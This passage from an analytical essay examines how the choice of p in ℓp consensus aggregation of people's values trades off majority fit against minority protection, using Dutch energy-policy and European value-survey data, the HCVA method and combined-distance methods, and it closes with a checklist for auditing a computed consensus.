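The kind of disagreement can be a better reason for choosing a particular p. Whether a wind farm keeps costs down is partly a factual question, and a resident whose judgement is far from everyone else's may be mistaken, which favours a low p for interpretations. How much costs should matter is not a factual question, so a resident with an unusual ranking has a stronger claim to protection. Unusual factual judgements can deserve protection too, since wheelchair users may be the only people who know whether a building is accessible.

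The encoding sometimes limits the choice of p. With p = 1, the Dutch rankings give a usable answer but the judgements do not, so a council that wants the majority's ranking still needs a higher p for the judgements.

Choosing two values of p also makes it easier to reach a preferred conclusion. Ten candidate values for each part give 100 combinations, and some may well favour the option an official already wanted. The council should therefore write down its reasons for using two values before it sees which options they favour.

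### What a higher p costs

For the Dutch rankings, going from p = 1 to p = ∞ cuts the largest residual from 3.0 places to 2.0 and raises the mean residual by only 8%. The increase is small because the residents agree so little that no ranking fits them well. The consensus at p = ∞ puts all five values in third place, and the p = 1 ranking is only about 7% closer to residents' rankings than this complete tie.

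For the Dutch judgements, moving from p = 1 to p = ∞ lowers the largest residual from 1.0 to 0.5. Lera-Leri and colleagues report that the mean residual rises sevenfold, but their published matrix implies a 5.4-fold increase. At p = 1 the consensus is 0 everywhere, so the mean residual is the share of 1s in the data, which averages 0.093 over the 30 entries. At p = ∞ every residual is 0.5. A sevenfold increase would need a starting mean of about 0.071.

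The same matrix gives the residuals at other values of p:

| p | Largest residual | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.093 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.143 |
| 3 | 0.940 | 0.241 |
| 10 | 0.649 | 0.429 |
| ∞ | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Between p = 1 and p = 2, the mean rises by more than half, but the largest residual hardly changes. That residual belongs to the three or so residents who linked leadership to becoming a major energy supplier.

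The people who gain from a small increase in p belong to larger minorities. About 35% of residents linked nature and landscape to large-scale sites, and their residual on that entry falls from 1 to 0.65 at p = 2. A council that cares about such a group should track that group's residual rather than the largest residual in the whole table, which would make p = 2 appear to have no effect.

The guidelines leave the decision-maker to judge whether a smaller distance to the minority justifies a higher average residual.

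### A consensus with nothing in it

For the Dutch judgements, the table of zeros at p = 1 and the table of halves at p = ∞ both leave the six options tied. The table of halves also fits most residents worse. A resident who recorded k of the 30 possible links differs from the zeros by a total of k and from the halves by a total of 15, so the halves are further from everyone who recorded fewer than 15 links.

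The average resident recorded about 2.8 links. If more than 18.5% of residents had recorded 15 or more, the average would have to be higher, so the egalitarian table of halves is further in total from at least 81% of residents. By straight-line distance, it is further from everyone with seven links or fewer, who make up at least 65% of residents. It does better only when distance is measured by a person's single worst entry.

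Values of p in between do carry information. The table below averages the consensus judgements of each option over the five values, which amounts to scoring the options with equal value weights, and compares the result with the points that participants gave:

| Option | Mean points | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Municipality leads | 29.05 | 0.158 | 0.279 | 0.445 |
| Residents do it | 21.72 | 0.156 | 0.278 | 0.445 |
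| Large-scale sites | 15.01 | 0.104 | 0.208 | 0.419 |
| Storage | 12.96 | 0.043 | 0.161 | 0.406 |
| Market decides | 9.39 | 0.053 | 0.174 | 0.411 |
| Major supplier | 4.71 | 0.041 | 0.157 | 0.403 |

The order of the options is the same at p = 2, 3 and 10, with the municipality very slightly ahead of the residents each time, so the council could use any of the three values for this decision. The order also matches the ranking by points, except that storage and the market are swapped. This match is only weak confirmation, because participants could explain only the options to which they had given points.

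### Reversals

With countries weighted by population, the European consensus changes direction more than once as p rises. The last column multiplies each judgement by the consensus grade of its value and adds the results:

| p | Grade for religiosity | Parenthood, under religiosity | Parenthood, under permissiveness | Parenthood, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.107 |
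| 2 | 0.495 | −0.128 | 0.059 | −0.034 |
| 3 | 0.521 | −0.154 | 0.015 | −0.073 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | −0.148 | −0.077 | −0.118 |

Permissiveness ranks first at p = 1 and p = 2, and religiosity at p = 3 and p = ∞. Lera-Leri and colleagues attribute the p = 1 result to populous countries such as Germany, France and Great Britain, whose extra influence decreases as p rises.

The combined score for parenthood by homosexual couples turns negative between p = 1 and p = 2, while permissiveness still ranks first. The order of the values reverses only between p = 2 and p = 3, so an analyst who checked only the order would miss the earlier change in the consensus recommendation. The combined score for divorce falls from 0.33 to 0.08 but stays positive throughout.

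The labels also make the reversal in the ranking look larger than it is. At p = 2 the two values have grades of 0.495 and 0.505, and at p = 3 they have 0.521 and 0.479. If the researchers had applied the 0.05 tie threshold they used for the Dutch rankings, permissiveness would lead at p = 1, the values would tie at p = 2 and p = 3, and religiosity would lead at p = ∞.

When a reversal occurs within the range of p that a council considers reasonable, it is honest to report that the order depends on how much weight minorities get. Publishing a single order for one p would present a political choice as a technical one.

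### Removing one stakeholder

At p = ∞, removing the person with the lowest or highest answer moves the midrange by half the gap to the next answer. Removing Georgia from the full set of 34 countries leaves Montenegro's 0.87 as the highest grade for religiosity and lowers the consensus from 0.580 to 0.545, but religiosity still ranks first.

The 12 countries that Lera-Leri and colleagues print in full make a more fragile example, because most of the other religious countries are missing. Their grades run from Czechia's 0.22 to Croatia's 0.61, and then jump to Georgia's 0.94. With equal influence weights, the consensus grade for religiosity is:

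| p | All 12 countries | Without Georgia |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 to 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ∞ | 0.58 | 0.415 |

At p = 10 and above, Georgia alone determines which value ranks first. The other 11 countries could agree on a consensus that favours permissiveness, and adding Georgia would reverse it.

Low values of p are not always safer, though. The 34 countries split evenly around 0.5. With equal weights at p = 1, removing any country from the upper half leaves a median of 0.48, and removing any from the lower half leaves 0.51. The consensus changes little, but removing any one country can decide the order of the values. An analyst should therefore record changes in order as well as in the numbers.

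When p is high, one person can noticeably change the consensus even in a large survey. If only one of 795 residents has a given link, the consensus on that entry is 0.001 at p = 2, 0.03 at p = 3, 0.32 at p = 10 and 0.5 at p = ∞. Annotators read the residents' values from written comments, so that one link could be a misreading.

High values of p also reward exaggeration. At p = 1, somebody above the median can't raise the consensus by giving a more extreme answer, but at p = ∞ the person with the highest answer raises it by half of whatever they add.

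Sensitivity to one person is sometimes intended. A council chooses a high p to protect whoever is furthest from the consensus, so the consensus has to respond to that person. The council can use the test to identify them and check whether their answers reflect the views of a neglected minority, a joke or a typing error.

### Who sets p

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that equal weighting, population weighting, consensus and max-min rules reflect different priorities, and suggests that high-stakes uses may need a participatory or institutional justification for the rule. In the Dutch and European examples, researchers chose which values of p to report. A real council would need a better basis for choosing p, and Abia Alonso and colleagues list the difficulty of finding p as the main practical drawback of intermediate values.

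Trevorrow and Ajmeri, in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, derive p from the stakeholders' own views about fairness. Their 2025 method, HCVA for short, works as follows:

1. Each stakeholder grades egalitarianism against utilitarianism on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. The algorithm computes the consensus grade at p = 1, 1.1, 1.2 and so on, until another step makes a difference of less than 0.005.
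3. It averages all these consensus grades and picks the p whose consensus is closest to the average.
4. It uses that p to aggregate the stakeholders' value preferences and judgements.

The third step is meant to avoid favouring any one p in advance, but as described it selects p by how lopsided the residents' grades are, regardless of which side the majority is on. Oddly, a mostly utilitarian town and a mostly egalitarian one can therefore end up with the same rule. Suppose five residents of one town grade egalitarianism at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1, and five residents of another grade it at 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0. At every p, the consensus grade in one town is 1 minus the grade in the other. The averages mirror each other in the same way, so the closest p is the same in both towns.

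The paper's main test is consistent with this concern. It uses the 2016 European Social Survey, with traditionalism and hedonism as the values and an EU-wide social benefit scheme as the only action. People who agree that a fair society needs small differences in living standards count as egalitarian, and those who disagree count as utilitarian. In the five countries whose data the paper prints, between 57% and 88% of people with a view were egalitarian. Yet HCVA selected p = 2.5, close to the transition point of 2.2.

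(The survey question is also a rough proxy, as Trevorrow and Ajmeri acknowledge. A person can want similar living standards for everyone without wanting the most unusual opinion to count heavily in a consensus.)

The researchers then let each of 23 countries vote for whichever consensus was closest to its own value system:

| Method | Countries that ranked it first | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| HCVA, p = 2.5 | 10 | 76 |
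| Transition point, p = 2.2 | 7 | 70 |
| p = 1 | 4 | 27 |
| Several values of p combined | 1 | 39 |
| p = 10 | 1 | 18 |

The Borda score gives a method more points the higher each country ranks it. When individual respondents voted instead of countries, about 58% ranked HCVA first.

The top two methods produce almost identical consensuses, so the votes exaggerate the difference between them. To two decimals, the scheme scores −0.03 under traditionalism and 0.01 under hedonism in both, and the only difference is the preference for traditionalism over hedonism, which is 0.36 in one and 0.35 in the other. The median residual was lower at the transition point (0.062) than for HCVA (0.114). With invented data on people's principles, the transition point won the votes in seven of eight cases, and HCVA won only where people's principles closely matched their values.

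Closeness to people's values may be the wrong test for this kind of method. A town could prefer an egalitarian rule even knowing that it produces a consensus further from most residents' values. Trevorrow and Ajmeri leave principles out of the scoring because including them would have guaranteed a win for HCVA.

Asking people about principles also gives them a reason to answer strategically. Someone who knows their opinion is unusual gains from claiming to be an egalitarian. The paper rules this out by assuming that people answer behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without taking their own position into account.

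Experiments on compromise give some idea of what people might choose. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked participants which of three health proposals was the best compromise between three equal groups. For example, one proposal might save the groups $1, $101 and $101 per medical visit, and another $51 each. The first has the larger sum (203 compared with 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 compared with 10,201). When one proposal had the larger sum and another had the larger product, participants strongly preferred the one with the larger product.

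The product rule, known as the Nash product, penalises inequality more than a sum does but less than a rule that counts only the worst-off group. Moore and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people preferred the largest total to the best result for the worst-off. Together these findings favour a rule between the sum and the worst-off rule, but they don't identify a particular p, because the participants compared how much groups benefited, not how far apart opinions were.

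A more direct approach would be to show residents the consensus at three or four values of p, and the decisions each implies, and ask which they would accept. The council would still need a rule for combining their replies, and it can't settle every choice of rule with another survey. If it chooses the rule publicly before the survey begins, at least no one can pick the rule to suit the outcome.

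### Using several values of p at once

*A general approach for computing a consensus in group decision making* (Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2023) minimises a sum of several ℓp distances, so a group need not choose a single p. Simply adding the distances does not work, because the total of all the residuals is far bigger than the largest one. In the paper's example, the total is 184.17 and the largest residual is 4, so the p = 1 term dominates and the combined consensus is exactly the utilitarian one.

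Their remedy is to divide each distance by the smallest value it can take on its own:

minimise Σ ‖Ax − b‖ₚ / ηₚ over the chosen values of p,

where ηₚ is the minimum at that p. The analyst solves each single problem first to find ηₚ, then solves the combined one, which is still convex. The scaling also removes the dependence on the number of people that an unscaled mixture has.

The researchers tried this on a forest plan in Lycksele, Sweden, for which seven recreational users had compared five criteria in pairs:

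| Distances minimised | Largest residual | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 6.00 | 1.05 |
| p = 2 | 4.57 | 1.20 |
| p = ∞ | 4.00 | 3.03 |
| p = 1 and ∞, unscaled | 6.00 | 1.05 |
| p = 1 and ∞, scaled | 4.00 | 1.13 |
| p = 1, 2 and ∞, scaled | 4.00 | 1.15 |

The scaled combination of p = 1 and p = ∞ has the same largest residual as p = ∞ alone, but its mean residual is 1.13 instead of 3.03. Most of the apparent increase in mean residual under the egalitarian consensus was therefore avoidable. Many solutions tie at p = ∞, and the solver had returned one with a high mean residual. Adding the p = 1 term selects a much better one. Anyone reporting how much a high p raises the mean residual should first check that the solver's choice among tied solutions has not inflated the figure.

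Salas-Molina and colleagues call the scaled result balanced because the terms contribute almost equally to the sum, but terms that contribute equally can still differ in influence. Here the largest residual is at its minimum and the mean is 8% above its minimum, so the result is at the egalitarian end by the first measure and near the utilitarian end by the second.

Scaling does not move the combined consensus for the Dutch judgements away from the table of zeros either. For each entry, at least one resident answered 1, so lowering the largest residual by 0.01 requires raising all 30 entries by 0.01. That reduces the scaled p = ∞ term by 0.02 but increases the scaled p = 1 term by about 0.09.

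The strongest practical argument for combining distances is that p = 1, 2 and ∞ are easy to explain, because they minimise the mean residual, the mean squared residual and the largest residual respectively. Salas-Molina and colleagues could not find an equally clear meaning for other values. They also found little difference between p = 3 and p = ∞ in the forest data, but warn that this may not hold elsewhere. It does not hold for the Dutch judgements, where the largest residual is 0.94 at p = 3 and 0.5 at p = ∞.

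Minorities can also be protected by a blocking rule instead of a distance. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study which options a society should consent to. One of their rules lets a minority block an option, and the minority's blocking power depends on how much approval the option has. The rule moves smoothly between majority support and proportional protection for minorities. A council that mainly wants to avoid imposing something intolerable may find a blocking rule more natural than a shift in an average.

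### One agreement or several

No choice of p helps much if people belong to separate camps, because the consensus will either be close to one camp's values or fall between the camps. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues allow for such camps by defining a society's value system as several group value systems and an assignment of each person to one of them.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues compute such groups from the same two sources as the ℓp method. Each person repeatedly moves their value system towards those of the people within their tolerance, while a pull towards their own original answers holds them back. The number of groups depends on the tolerance, which the researchers took from the distances between pairs of participants:

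| Tolerance | Groups among 876 Dutch participants | Groups among the European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 45 | 11 |
| Median | 8 | 2 |
| Upper quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Maximum | 1 | Not run |

At the lowest tolerance, the Dutch participants formed one large group and many tiny ones, often of a single person. The researchers preferred the eight groups at the median. Becoming a major energy supplier is the first choice of one of these groups and the last choice of another.

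One of the two European groups consists mostly of western countries and leans towards permissiveness. The other consists mostly of eastern countries, plus Italy and Portugal, and leans towards religiosity. The paper says the religious group judges both divorce and parenthood by homosexual couples more favourably. The labels appear to be the wrong way round, since in the country data Denmark, France and Germany judge both actions positively under both values and Georgia judges both negatively. Comparing a consensus with a few familiar inputs is an easy way to catch such errors.

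Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report substantially higher utilities for their groups than for the ℓp consensus. But they measure utility by the same weighted squared distance that their method minimises within each group, while the ℓp consensuses at p = 1 and p = ∞ minimise different distances. They also leave out p = 2, the most similar method to theirs.

Adding groups also improves the fit almost automatically, because each group could keep the old common consensus, so letting it choose its own cannot lower its total utility. For the five residents who answered 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1, the squared distances from the overall mean add up to 0.628. Putting the fifth resident in a separate group reduces the sum to 0.05, and giving everyone their own group reduces it to 0. It would be fairer to test whether the groups predict the answers of people left out of the calculation, or to add a penalty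 for each extra group.

Several agreements are useful where a council can act differently in different places, for example by offering storage in one village and large-scale sites in another. Even if the council must make one decision for everybody, the grouping helps to show whether a single consensus is close to what many people think or falls between groups, where few or no people's views lie.

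### A checklist for a computed consensus

Someone who receives a finished consensus value system can ask its makers for the following:

- the number of people whose answers are missing, and the influence weight of everyone included;
- the p used for preferences and the p used for interpretations, with reasons that predate the results;
- the mean residual from a blank consensus, such as a complete tie or a table of zeros, to see how much better the real one fits;
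- the full range of equally good solutions wherever p is 1 or ∞;
- every p at which two values change places or a different option comes out best;
- the largest change from removing any one stakeholder, and whether it alters an order;
- the residuals of the particular minorities that the decision affects most;
- the share of people whose own value system would lead to the same decision as the consensus.
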